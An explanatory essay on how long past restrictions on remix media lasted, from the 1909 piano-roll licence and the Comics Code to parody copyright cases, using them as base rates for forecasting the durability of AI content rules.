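# Past restrictions on remix media and how long AI content rules may last

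## How to measure whether a restriction lasted

Governments, courts and online platforms now have rules for content that artificial intelligence makes or alters. Some require labels on synthetic images. Others ban certain deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos that appear to show a real person or event. These rules are too new for their own record to show whether anyone will still apply them in five or ten years. Restrictions on older media have a longer record. Comics, fan fiction, sampled music, altered films and video mashups all alarmed people and faced restrictions, and in most cases enough time has passed to see what became of those restrictions.

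Most of these are remix media, meaning works that reuse or alter existing works, such as a hip-hop track built on a few seconds of an old record or a story that a fan writes about somebody else's characters. Comics belong here partly because many of them adapt or parody other works, and partly because public alarm over them led to a series of bans and codes. That alarm was a media panic, a burst of public worry about a new medium that is often out of proportion to the evidence of harm.

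A restriction is any binding rule that limits making or sharing a kind of content. It can be a public rule, which a state makes through a law or court ruling, or a private rule, which a trade association, website or community makes. Many restrictions on remix media come from copyright, the author's right to control copying and some other uses of a work for a limited time. A licence is permission to make such a use, usually for payment. American law also allows fair use, which needs no permission. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market.

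Each restriction has one of four outcomes. It is in force if officials, judges or companies still apply it, and dormant if it remains on the books but nobody applies it. It is replaced if another rule now serves the same purpose. It has ended if a legislature repealed it, a court struck it down, its term ran out or its makers abandoned it.

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust for what is special about the current case. Those past cases are called the reference class, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

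### Two accounts of panic

Most writing on media panics traces how the fear develops. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), describes a loop with four stages. A new technology starts to fill children's time, and adults connect it with whatever already worries them about the young. Politicians take up the worry, which earns them headlines, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory from earlier technologies, so they start over, asking about smartphones what their predecessors asked about radio. Their results arrive too slowly to guide policy, and by then the worry has moved to a newer technology.

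Orben's opening example is radio. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to see their children put down the phone and listen to a radio play. Research did not settle the concerns about radio, and people moved on to television. Scholars disagree about how quickly such shifts happen. Some think interest in the old technology collapses almost at once, while others think it fades slowly.

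*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), a paper for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, plots public fear of a technology over time in a curve called the Tech Panic Cycle. Fear is low during "Trusting Beginnings", when few people know the technology. It climbs during "Rising Panic", as threatened industries, campaigners, journalists and politicians amplify one another, up to a peak labeled the height of hysteria. It drops during "Deflating Fears", once the public has used the technology and found it ordinary, and in "Moving On" the campaigners find a new target. Grady and Castro fit the curve to printed books, recorded sound and film, and in May 2023 they placed generative AI in Rising Panic, short of the peak. They advised legislators to hold off on any law aimed at generative AI until the final stage.

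In Orben's account, a newer worry replaces the old one, while in Grady and Castro's, familiarity gradually reduces it. Neither mechanism removes a rule. If attention moves elsewhere, politicians face less pressure to pass new restrictions, but presumably also less pressure to repeal existing ones.

Grady and Castro's one claim about rules is that earlier policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the printing press, the phonograph or the Cinématographe, an early film camera and projector. They contradict this when they discuss film, reporting that politicians of the 1920s began "heavily regulating" what films could show. The British Board of Film Censors went from two rules in 1913 to seven by 1926, and later banned the gangster film *The Public Enemy*. Local authorities in Birmingham and Kent banned *Scarface* in 1932. In the 1980s, after an outcry over violent home videos, Parliament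 made it illegal to supply a video that the board had not approved. The printing press is an even odder example, since England required printers to get official approval until 1695. Their American film example, the Motion Picture Production Code, was an industry code rather than a law, which is one reason to keep public and private rules separate.

The mistake does little to weaken their advice, which rests mainly on how many past fears came to nothing. But it would ruin a forecast, because anyone who believed that past panics left few rules behind would conclude that there was nothing to count.

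Orben credits the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's 1954 attack on comic books with helping to bring about restrictive legislation, then observes that teenage aggression continued anyway. She, too, does not follow what happened to the rules, which is outside her subject. Both accounts are about the rise and fall of fear. Counting restrictions requires knowing when each rule began, whether anyone applied it, and when it stopped.

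### Player-piano rolls, 1906 to 2026

Piano rolls show how much the two histories can differ. A player piano plays from a strip of perforated paper. As the strip passes over a row of air ducts, each hole lets in air that triggers a note. The roll counts as an early remix medium because it reuses an existing composition in a new form. In the United States in the early 1900s, a manufacturer could buy one copy of the sheet music, cut thousands of rolls from it and owe the composer nothing more.

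*The Menace of Mechanical Music*, by the bandleader John Philip Sousa (1906), attacked both piano rolls and phonograph records. Sousa argued that children would stop practising once music came without effort, and that amateur musicians would disappear, followed by music teachers. He asked whether the "national throat" would weaken and the national chest shrink, and whether mothers would leave machines to sing their babies to sleep. Late in the essay, he wrote that he was prompted to write it because composers received nothing from the machines and Congress was considering a bill that would give them the exclusive right to make devices that play their music.

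Patrick Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, reads Sousa's essay as one move in a copyright campaign. In June 1906 Sousa had told a congressional committee that a record was a kind of writing, which the Constitution let Congress protect, and that selling a thousand discs made from one purchased score was unfair. S. T. Cameron of the American Graphophone Company replied that he had paid for the sheet music and owed nothing more, just as the seller of a cornet cannot charge the buyer for every tune. He also pointed out that Sousa's own band was under contract to make records. Warfield thinks Sousa knew that neither law nor fairness would persuade a public that liked its music cheap, and so emphasized the threat to amateur musicians instead. Sousa may well have believed in that danger too. Still, the essay contained both a panic and a claim for payment,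 and the two developed separately afterward.

The claim for payment first failed in court. The publisher White-Smith had sued the Apollo Company over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", when American manufacturers were making more than a million rolls a year. Justice William Day (1908), in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, wrote for the Supreme Court that copyright law forbade copying, and that a copy of a piece of music was "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Even the people who made rolls could not read them as music, so Day considered a roll part of a machine. He allowed that manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but held that this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result but remarked that it gave copyright less scope than its own logic required.

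Congress responded within thirteen months. The Copyright Act of 4 March 1909 gave composers control over mechanical reproduction of their music, but once a composer had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another by paying two cents for each roll or disc. Warfield traces this compulsory licence to fear of monopoly, since rivals had accused the Aeolian Company, a maker of rolls, of signing music publishers to exclusive contracts to shut out competitors. The rule requires manufacturers to pay but also prevents composers from refusing, which is why Sousa complained to Congress in 1924 that the licence had taken money out of his pocket.

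By 1923, Sousa was no longer alarmed. When he met Thomas Edison that year, he said that Edison's talking machine had done "more to promote good taste in music than any other agency", and the threat to amateur musicians did not come up. The player piano almost disappeared from American homes over the next decade or so.

The licence is still in force under section 115 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Scope of exclusive rights in nondramatic musical works*, and now covers digital delivery as well as physical records. The US Copyright Office's *Compulsory License for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* lists its limits. The licence applies to the composition, never to somebody else's recording of it. A licensee may arrange the song to suit a performer's style but may not change its basic melody or fundamental character. So a band can record a cover version over the songwriter's objection, but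 a producer who wants to use two seconds of the original record needs a different permission.

People still use the licence. Under the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025), a record company using it in 2026 owes 13.1 cents or 2.52 cents a minute, whichever is more, for each song on each disc or permanent download. The 13.1-cent rate rises to 13.6 cents in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google have filed proposals for what they should pay songwriters from 2028 to 2032, as Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) reported in October.

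The outcome is "in force" after 117 years, counting the rule as continuous even though Congress replaced the whole 1909 Act in 1976. This seems better than marking the original clause as replaced, as a strict scorer could, because the same people owe the same kind of payment for the same act. "In force" also doesn't measure how heavy a burden the rule is. The rate has risen nearly sevenfold since 1909 while American consumer prices have risen more than thirtyfold, so the payment costs a record company far less in real terms than it did at the start.

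### Two estimators

Suppose somebody has scored a list of past restrictions in this way and wants a forecast from it. One simple estimate is a share. If *s* out of *n* restrictions lasted, the estimated chance that the next comparable one will last is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes, before looking at any cases, that every true share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then averages the shares, weighting each by how well it fits the cases. This keeps small samples from producing certainty. One success out of one gives 2/3 instead of 100%, ten out of ten gives 11/12, and no cases gives 1/2. The rule's weakness is that it ignores time, so a restriction that began last year and one from 1909 each add one to *s*.

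The other estimate uses time directly. A rule-year is one rule in force for one year. Divide the number of endings by the total number of rule-years, and the result is a yearly ending rate, *h*. If that rate stays constant, a rule has a chance of about 1 − *h*Δ of getting through any short stretch of time Δ. Multiplying the chances for many such stretches gives

exp(−*ht*)

as the chance of lasting *t* more years. Rules still in force fit in easily, because they contribute their years to the total and no ending. The formula breaks down when nothing on the list has ended: *h* is then zero, and the forecast is that every rule will last for ever.

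Both estimates require deciding how to count dormant and replaced rules. Since the question is whether anyone will still apply a rule, a dormant rule counts as having ended when people stopped applying it. A replaced rule has ended for someone who cares about that particular text, but has survived for someone who wants to know whether makers will still face a restriction. Where this choice changes the estimate, it is best to calculate it both ways.

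The 1909 licence and a US rule requiring labels on altered films lasted for very different lengths of time. The labelling rule ended after three years.

| Reference class | Endings | Rule-years | Yearly ending rate | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film label alone | 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 19% |
| 1909 licence alone | 0 | 117 | 0 | 100% |
| Both pooled | 1 | 120 | 0.008 | 96% |

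Adding one old rule to the list moves the forecast from 19% to 96%. The share estimate for the same pair is (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50%.

The 96% is not a reliable estimate for either kind of rule, because it averages the two as if they had the same yearly risk of ending, which they almost certainly did not. Of the 120 rule-years behind it, 117 come from a single rule. At the pooled rate, a rule would have only about a one in forty chance of ending within its first three years. At the film label's rate, the chance of a rule lasting 117 years would be exp(−39), or about one in a hundred million billion.

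The 19% estimate is no more reliable, because it rests on a single restriction that ended after three years. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of lasting five years runs from under 1% to about 96%.

More sensible ways of combining the pair also give different answers. A forecaster who thinks a new rule is equally likely to resemble the film label or the licence would average 19% and 100% to get about 59%. Another might object that AI rules are young, and that the licence's ninetieth year is no guide to a rule's third. Counting only the first ten years of each rule leaves 13 rule-years and one ending, which gives 68%.

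More cases help only if they are well chosen. Whether a rule is public or private, and whether it bans something or puts a price on it, could matter more than its age. A forecaster should settle such groupings before looking at the outcomes, because it is easy to find one afterwards that gives the desired number. The list must also include rules that failed. A list drawn up from memory will contain too many survivors, because a label that disappeared after three years is easier to overlook than a licence that record companies pay for every month.

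## Comic books: the bans and codes of 1948 to 1955 and what became of them

Between 1948 and 1955, comic books faced more kinds of restriction than most media have. Police forces listed forbidden titles, legislatures in North America and Europe passed bans, and American publishers twice wrote codes for themselves.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955), the monthly circulation of American comic books rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. By 1954 roughly a fifth of the output dealt with crime or horror. *Bogeymen and the Law*, by Janice Dickin McGinnis, describes the typical crime comic as fifty frames of criminals planning and committing a crime, one in which the police arrive, and a last one in which the criminals are lectured and sent to jail.

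### The campaign against crime comics

Teachers were the first to complain about comic books, in the 1930s, partly because children could now choose their own reading for ten cents. Churches and civic groups joined them, and after the war so did psychiatrists worried about juvenile delinquency. The first bans came in the spring of 1948, and *Dick Tracy Gets Smacked Down* (John Burchill, 2015) mentions three. Detroit's police forbade newsstands to sell 36 comic books, which the police commissioner called "loaded with communist teachings, sex, and racial discrimination". Hillsdale, Michigan, adopted Detroit's list. In Indianapolis, magazine distributors, city officials and civic groups together banned 35 titles.

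In the same season the US Supreme Court made such bans harder to write. In *Winters v. New York*, decided on 29 March 1948, the Court struck down, by six to three, a state law against magazines made up mainly of crime news or stories of bloodshed and lust, "so massed" that they incited crime. The majority held that nobody could tell in advance what "massed" meant. Justice Stanley Reed added that the line between informing and entertaining was too elusive to be used to decide which publications deserved protection. But the majority said legislatures could still act against such magazines if they wrote clearer laws, and over the next decade many tried.

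Some publishers tried to head off the bans by forming an association on 1 July 1948 and adopting a six-point code with its own seal. Only twelve major publishers joined, and they produced about a third of all comic books. Dell, the largest publisher, had no crime titles and stayed out because it feared that a shared seal would protect the companies that did. Some members resigned because they disliked being associated with other members, and some because they would not meet the standards. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics, though the remaining members still printed "Conforms to the Comics Code" on their covers. This first code therefore counts as having ended after two years.

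The best-known campaigner was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated delinquent children. He had publicly attacked comics since 1948, and in the spring of 1954 he published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which argued that comics taught children criminal methods and dulled them to violence. The book helped bring about restrictive laws, as Orben notes, but it came after the Detroit list and four years after Canada made crime comics a criminal offence. Kristin Moore, in *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent*, calls the book a catalyst for the American laws rather than their cause.

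The book prompted a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency to begin its study of the mass media with comics. It held hearings in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June 1954. Wertham testified that Hitler "was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry" (Emma Brodfuehrer Hastings, *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*, 2022). Most of the other experts disagreed with him. The psychiatrist Lauretta Bender said she had made Superman capes with her young patients and had seen no injuries worse than bumps. Newspapers paid more attention to William Gaines, publisher of the horror line EC, who defended a cover showing a severed head as being in good taste.

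The subcommittee's March 1955 report rejected government censorship outright. It also rejected the idea that critics had to prove harm, and recommended that publishers eliminate anything with the potential to harm children. The senators wrote that "other ways and means must- and will- be found" if the industry failed to regulate itself.

### What Wertham's files contained

*Seduction of the Innocent* has no citations, so for decades nobody could check its cases. Wertham's papers became widely available only in 2010, and Carol Tilley, a librarianship scholar at the University of Illinois, compared his notes with the book. She published her findings in 2012, and the university's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* summarizes them. The book quotes a 13-year-old on probation as a devoted Batman reader to suggest that the comic encouraged homosexual behaviour. It omits that, according to Wertham's notes, the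 boy preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other boy in the case had earlier sexually assaulted him. Wertham split the remarks of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, so that they seem to come from five boys, and omitted Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of a girl named Dorothy without mentioning her gang membership, her reading disability, or that he had never met her.

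Tilley concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", as quoted in the SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*. Amy Kiste Nyberg, who wrote the standard history of the Comics Code, defends him in part. In her view, he practised a social psychiatry that looked at a child's whole culture, but he let popular magazines reduce it to anecdotes because he knew anecdotes would persuade readers. That may explain why he relied on case histories, but it doesn't excuse changing them.

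Even accurate cases would have proved little. McGinnis points out that because nearly all children read comics, it meant nothing that delinquent children did too. Tilley cites market surveys in which more than 90 per cent of American children were readers. At that rate, even if every delinquent read comics, learning that a child read them would raise the odds that the child was delinquent by only about a ninth.

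This shows that the most famous evidence against comics was unreliable, but not that comics were harmless. Tilley's article appeared a year after the Comics Code ended, too late to affect the industry's own rules.

### How the Comics Code worked

After the hearings, publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America, which adopted the Comics Code on 26 October 1954. The association hired Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to administer the code, with five women as reviewers. Members submitted each issue before printing. The reviewers checked it against the code's 41 provisions and approved it, rejected it or listed changes. Once it was approved, or the publisher had made the changes, the issue could carry a stamp-shaped seal reading "Approved by the Comics Code Authority".

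Hastings reports that by late December 1954 Murphy had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings. Murphy said a quarter of the changes were to play down women's curves. The Code banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls, cannibalism and the walking dead, and no title could contain "horror" or "terror". A title could contain "crime", but not in letters much larger than the other words, and the word could never appear alone on a cover. Criminals had to be punished in every story, and no story could encourage disrespect for police or judges. Writers could not joke about divorce, and reviewers cut slang.

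The 1948 code had contained some of the same rules and had failed. The new one worked because publishers depended on wholesalers to get comics into shops. Thirteen national distributors handled all the comic books in the country. They decided how many copies each local wholesaler should get, and often lent the publisher up to a quarter of an issue's expected income. About 950 independent wholesalers and 400 branches of the American News Company then delivered the comics to roughly 100,000 newsdealers. A publisher had to print at least 300,000 copies of an issue and, by the committee's estimate, sell around 65 per cent of them to break even, and it could not come close to that without wholesalers. After October 1954 the wholesalers agreed to handle only comics with the seal, apart from those of Dell and *Classics Illustrated*, a series of literary adaptations. Murphy could therefore enforce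 the code without legal powers, because almost no newsdealers would receive an issue he had rejected.

Gaines dropped his five crime and horror titles because distributors refused to carry them, according to Comics Forum's *Operation Clean Up* (2013). In his farewell editorial he sarcastically predicted "an immediate drop in the crime and juvenile delinquency rate". He refused at first to join the new association, but gave in when wholesalers would not take his other comics either. He then quarrelled with Murphy over a science fiction story. In the best-known version, Murphy objected that its hero, an astronaut, was black, though Nyberg has found two other versions. Gaines resigned on 25 October 1955, closed his comic books and concentrated on *Mad*, which the Code did not cover because he had turned it into a magazine.

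Moore cites estimates by the media historian Shawna Kidman that comic sales fell by half between 1954 and 1955, that the number of publishers had halved by 1956, and that monthly titles fell from about 600 to about 200. The Code does not explain all of this decline. Nyberg also blames distribution problems and the loss of young readers to television, and public pressure had closed some titles before Murphy's office opened. But the distributors and the Code were largely responsible for the disappearance of American horror comics, which lasted until the Code changed.

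### The Code's slow end

The Code changed in 1971. According to Stephanie Boluk's *The Comics Code* (2007), the US health department worked with Marvel's Stan Lee on a Spider-Man story against drug abuse. The reviewers refused it because it showed drugs, and Lee published it without the seal. Nyberg's account, based on the association's own files, is less flattering to Marvel. Marvel's request prompted the publishers to review the Code, and they drafted a looser one in December 1970. On 1 February 1971, the day the new text took effect, they met to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised that it would publish nothing without approval after the Spider-Man issues. Marvel then stayed in the system for thirty years. The revised Code allowed horror comics again, permitted vampires if writers handled them "in the classic tradition" of books like *Dracula*, and set rules for depicting drugs.

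Defiance by the biggest publisher loosened the Code, but a new way of selling comics weakened it. According to Comics Beat, the underground and alternative comics of the 1970s showed that comics without a seal could find readers. Distributors then appeared who dealt only in comics, took orders in advance and shipped straight to specialist shops. These shops were willing to sell unsealed comics, so new publishers no longer needed the association, and its members set up separate lines that bypassed review. By the late 1970s only Archie, Marvel, Harvey and DC were still active in it.

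In the 1980s DC told the other publishers that the 1971 code was an embarrassment and threatened to drop the seal. They responded in 1989 with a two-part code. It had general principles for the public and detailed guidelines that the association forbade anyone to release, so parents could no longer find out exactly what the seal guaranteed. Marvel left in 2001. TIME's *R.I.P.: The Comics Code Authority* reported that by the end DC was submitting only its line for small children and a few superhero titles, including *Superman* but not *Wonder Woman*. DC quit in January 2011, and Archie, which had privately decided to leave a year earlier, followed within days. The association dissolved and gave the seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, a charity that defends comics against censorship.

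The Code is better scored as ended in 2011, after 56 years, than as replaced. It was meant to keep certain comics off newsstands entirely, whereas publishers now regulate their own content and sell comics for adults with an adult label. When Marvel left the Code, for example, it adopted what Paul Gravett, in *Seal of Approval*, calls a movie-style ratings system. Someone interested only in labels could score the Code as replaced, since parents can still get guidance from a comic's cover. The Code had lost most of its force well before the last publishers left.

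### The American laws

The Code did not spare publishers from legislation. Moore's chronology lists 26 states and territories that passed laws on comics, or on obscene publications including comics, between 1951 and 1962. Fifteen of them did so in 1955, when Murphy's office was already at work. Some laws banned sales to everyone, others banned only sales to minors, and a third type banned tie-in sales, in which a wholesaler made a newsdealer take horror comics to get *Time* or *Life*. North Dakota's law recommended that police and judges consult the Comics Code and its seal when deciding whether a comic was obscene, which made a private code evidence under a public law. Nebraska's officials wanted a stricter law but decided not to risk one, citing *Winters*.

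Washington State's law of March 1955 required shops to hold a licence to sell comics and required distributors to send copies to a state official. The state's supreme court struck down the licensing section in February 1958, and the legislature replaced the rest of the law in 1959.

Los Angeles County had made it a crime, with up to six months in jail, to sell or give a crime comic to anyone under 18. Magazine dealers sued, and on 24 June 1959 the California Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* on four grounds. The county had shown no close causal link between crime comics and delinquency, so it could not meet the constitutional test of a clear and present danger. The ordinance was too broad, covering any comic with five or more drawings of a crime, including a Bugs Bunny story about stolen diamonds and an adaptation of *Treasure Island*. It exempted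 true crime, scripture and newspaper strips, however gory, for no reason connected with protecting children. Its wording was also too vague for a shopkeeper to know, for example, whether a policeman's description of a murder was an "account" of crime. The judges suggested that a law dealing with how comics depicted crime might survive.

Moore gives the dates when the other state laws passed but doesn't say how often anyone used them or when each one lapsed. Some also covered far more than comics. It is safer to treat all 26 as a single group, because counting each one as a survivor or a failure would give one wave of imitation far too much weight in a base rate.

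### Canada, Britain and France

Canada's government at first refused to ban crime comics. In June 1948 Davie Fulton, an opposition member of parliament whose constituents had joined a letter-writing campaign by parents and teachers, asked for a law against them. The justice minister, James Ilsley, thought crime comics shocking, but he read out a draft ban and explained why he would not introduce it. He said that publishers would not know whether they were breaking it, that magazines only partly about crime would escape it, and that horror films would stay legal. He also said that all the letters had come from one province and that there was no evidence that comics caused crime. That November two boys aged 11 and 13, both heavy readers of crime comics, stole a rifle and shot a motorist dead near Dawson Creek in British Columbia. Fulton told Parliament about the case when he introduced his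 own bill in 1949.

Members then made the bill harsher by removing the requirement to prove that a comic corrupted anybody and the defence of not knowing what was in it. The law passed in December 1949 banned making or selling any publication made up substantially of pictures of real or fictitious crimes. Parliament did not want a censorship board, so it left enforcement to local police and courts.

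Canadian prosecutors hardly used the law. McGinnis and Burchill together record eight prosecutions, all between 1951 and 1955. Magistrates threw out two, and Ontario's appeal court quashed two convictions because prosecutors had worded the charges badly. The other four convictions stood. One was of Abe Roher, a Winnipeg lunch-counter owner fined five dollars for selling an undercover officer a copy of *Dick Tracy*. The province's chief justice upheld the verdict and said that teaching children to read with comics was like starting them on home-brewed liquor. In June 1955 a Montreal judge fined three distributors $1,000 each. The known fines under the law come to $3,005, plus costs.

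Fulton told US senators in 1954 that crime comics had almost disappeared from Canadian newsstands within about a year, then gradually returned. He blamed a public that had stopped watching the newsstands, customs officers who did not want to be censors, and publishers who were out of reach in the United States. McGinnis adds that counting prosecutions can understate a law's effect, because police and customs officers can threaten people with it without going to court. Even so, she credits the public campaign rather than the statute with ending crime comics.

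Fulton became justice minister himself in 1957, but no reported crime comics case followed. The offence stayed in the Criminal Code until 13 December 2018, when the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2018) removed it along with the definition of a crime comic. According to a summary on openparliament.ca, the act was meant to remove provisions that were obsolete, redundant or constitutionally doubtful. The law was thus enforced for about six years and dormant for 63. A forecaster who used only the dates on the statute book would count 69 years, more than ten times the period of known prosecutions.

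Britain's Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act took effect on 6 June 1955. It banned making, selling and importing comics that featured crime, violence or horror in a way likely to corrupt a child. Supporters in the Commons quoted Wertham at length. One opponent asked whether the minister should also remove the carvings on the ceiling of the crypt at Westminster Hall, which show people being boiled, grilled and stoned. Burchill, citing answers given to Parliament as late as 2008, counts only two prosecutions under the Act, both in 1970. The one trial he describes, over the underground comic *Nasty Tales*, was for possessing an obscene article for gain, an offence under a different law, so it is a poor guide to how prosecutors used the 1955 Act. The Act is dormant, and its last known use was in 1970.

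France's law of 16 July 1949 on publications for the young remains on the statute book, like the British Act, but French officials also still apply it, so it counts as in force. Moore, following the historian Richard Jobs, traces it to fears of delinquency and of American influence. The law set up a commission to watch over publications for children and barred the sale of adult material to minors. Children's books in France still carry a line citing it, and in July 2023 the interior minister used it to ban the sale to minors of *Bien trop petit*, a sexually explicit novel for teenagers. The commission may help explain why the law has lasted, because French officials have had the standing job of reading new publications, while in Canada somebody had to be angry enough about a particular comic to take it to the police.

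## Comics that adapt or parody other works

The campaigners of the 1950s objected to what comics showed. The owner of a work can also object to a comic that retells or mocks it, and can sue.

### Classics Illustrated

Albert Kanter launched *Classic Comics* in 1941 with a version of *The Three Musketeers*, and renamed the series *Classics Illustrated* in 1947. Each issue condensed one famous book into a few dozen pages of pictures and urged readers to read the original. Issues cost five cents more than an ordinary comic, and the series was controversial from the start, according to American Heritage's *Comics*. Most of the books were out of copyright, so Kanter could adapt them without permission, and critics could object only to the adaptations themselves.

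In *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham repeated a report that 25,000 American schools were using comics adapted from literature, and said that if this was true it was a serious indictment of American education. In his view the adaptations left out everything that made the books great, looked as bad as other comics, and hid good literature from children. Teachers who agreed with him also worried about pupils who wrote book reports without opening the book. The complaint is fair for a child who would otherwise have read *Moby-Dick*, but not for one who would never have read it, and Wertham had only his own impressions of which child was more common. If the 25,000 figure is roughly right, many teachers also disagreed with him.

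Kanter stayed out of the association that ran the Comics Code. In December 1954, according to Comics Forum's *Operation Clean Up*, he denied that he published comic books at all, and so saw "no basis for our joining". In May 1955 New York's governor signed a bill against comic books with "crime", "sex", "horror" or "terror" in the title, punishable by up to a year in prison. The bill covered picture stories "commonly known as comic books". Whether Kanter's publications fit that description might have mattered in court, because he had published an adaptation of *Crime and Punishment* in 1951.

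*Classics Illustrated* closed in 1971 after losing readers to television and cheap paperbacks, not because of censorship. Schools later became more accepting of long comics, helped by the Pulitzer Prize that Art Spiegelman won in 1992 for *Maus*, about his father's survival of the Holocaust. The Common Core, school standards that most American states adopted from 2010, lists graphic novels among the kinds of story that pupils in grades 6 to 12 should read.

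The old objection to telling stories in pictures has mostly disappeared, but people still object to particular comics. A Tennessee school board dropped *Maus* from its eighth-grade course in 2022 over swear words and a nude drawing, and in 2023 a Florida high school removed a graphic adaptation of Anne Frank's diary. Copyright also still restricts adaptations. Fred Fordham's 2018 graphic version of *To Kill a Mockingbird* needed the consent of Harper Lee's estate because the novel is still in copyright.

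### Mad's song parodies

In the early 1960s *Mad*, William Gaines's humour magazine, printed a bonus section of new lyrics to 57 old songs, naming each tune but including no music. One lyric, reprinted in Charles Cronin's commentary on the resulting lawsuit, turned Irving Berlin's "A Pretty Girl Is Like a Melody" into the complaints of a hypochondriac named Louella Schwartz. Berlin and other songwriters sued over 25 of the songs.

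When the owners of song copyrights sued *Mad* over its parody lyrics, precedent favoured them. In 1956 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the comedian Jack Benny over a television burlesque of the film *Gas Light*, holding that a parodist had no more right to copy than anyone else. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1958, which left the ruling standing. In *Berlin v. EC Publications, Inc* (1963), Judge Charles Metzner of the Southern District of New York accepted that a parody of a copyrighted work infringed it, but found that *Mad* had not parodied the songs. It had made fun of modern life "in original words and thought", and borrowed little from the old lyrics beyond their metre and an occasional phrase.

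Metzner ruled for *Mad* on 23 of the 25 songs, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Berlin v. E.C. Publ'ns, Inc*, and the songwriters appealed. In 1964 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, upheld his ruling on broader grounds. Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that parody and satire deserved substantial freedom. He held that a parodist could take as much as was needed to "recall or conjure up" the original, as long as the parody was not meant to meet the demand for the original and did not meet it. *Mad*'s Louella Schwartz parody was no substitute for Berlin's love song. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and *Mad* kept printing song parodies.

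### Disney and the Air Pirates

The *San Francisco Chronicle* dropped cartoonist Dan O'Neill's strip for good in 1970. According to Reason's *Disney's War Against the Counterculture*, he decided that America needed the destruction of Walt Disney. He recruited a few other cartoonists, named the group the Air Pirates after Mickey Mouse villains from the 1930s, and published two issues of *Air Pirates Funnies* in 1971. The group copied more than 17 Disney characters, along with their names, and showed them having sex and taking drugs.

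Disney sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the cartoonists to stop. In 1975 he made the order permanent without a trial because nobody disputed the facts. He also ordered them to give the infringing material to Disney's lawyers and left a magistrate to determine the damages.

On appeal, in *Walt Disney Productions v. the Air Pirates* (1978), the Ninth Circuit first considered the claim that copyright does not protect characters. A character in a novel may be little more than an idea, which copyright does not protect, but a cartoon character also has a particular look. The judges held that copying that look counted as copying the work.

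The trial judge had read the Benny ruling to mean that substantial copying could never be fair use. The appeal judges pointed out that this would make the defence useless, because copying that is not substantial does not infringe and needs no defence. They narrowed the ruling to a bar on near-verbatim copying and applied the "conjure up" test from the *Mad* case instead.

The Air Pirates failed that test too. Mickey Mouse is so famous that a hint would have brought him to mind, and a recognizable caricature is easy to draw, so the cartoonists could have copied less. Their joke was about the characters' wholesomeness rather than their looks, so it did not depend on exact drawings. O'Neill's side argued that the funniest parody is one that passes for the original at first glance. The judges replied that a parodist may take what is needed to conjure up the original, which can be less than the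 best parody would require. They rejected the free speech defence because the cartoonists could have made their point without Disney's drawings.

The court upheld Disney's copyright claim and sent the trademark and unfair competition claims back to the trial court. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 1979. O'Neill then drew Mickey again for a magazine, daring Disney to have him jailed for contempt. In 1980 Disney dropped the contempt charge and agreed not to collect its damages as long as the Air Pirates left its characters alone, which had been the aim of its lawsuit. Chua (2005) notes in *Messing with the Mouse* that both sides claimed victory.

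Chua also argues that courts tend to rule against parodies they find obscene, although obscenity has nothing to do with fair use. The two cases fit that theory, since *Mad*'s lyrics were clean and the Air Pirates' comics were not. They fit the official explanation equally well, since *Mad* took rhythms and a few phrases while the Air Pirates took whole figures. Later cases count against Chua. In *Elsmere Music Inc v. National Broadcasting Company* (1980), the Second Circuit excused a television sketch in which the leaders of Sodom try to improve their city's image by singing "I Love Sodom" to the tune of "I Love New York". In 1986 the Ninth Circuit excused "When Sonny Sniffs Glue", a parody of the ballad "When Sunny Gets Blue". The courts excused both parodies despite their bad taste, though both were short and neither could have replaced the original song.

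Courts have since moved the line between the two cases. The Second Circuit remarked in the Sodom case that a parodist may do more than conjure up the original. The Supreme Court took much the same view in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap song, and added that a borrower who mocks the original has a stronger claim than one who uses it to mock something else. Metzner cleared *Mad* because its lyrics did not make fun of the songs, a fact that would now count against it. *Mad* would probably still win, because it took so little. The Air Pirates would have a better argument today than they had in 1978, since they were mocking Disney's innocence, but they would still have to explain why they needed the whole drawing.

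The Benny rule lasted 22 years before a milder test replaced it. The Air Pirates ruling is still in force after 48 years, at least on the ownership of characters, and the Ninth Circuit relied on it in 2015 against a man who sold replica Batmobiles. The ruling protects a character only until the copyright runs out, and the copyright in the first Mickey Mouse cartoons expired on 1 January 2024.
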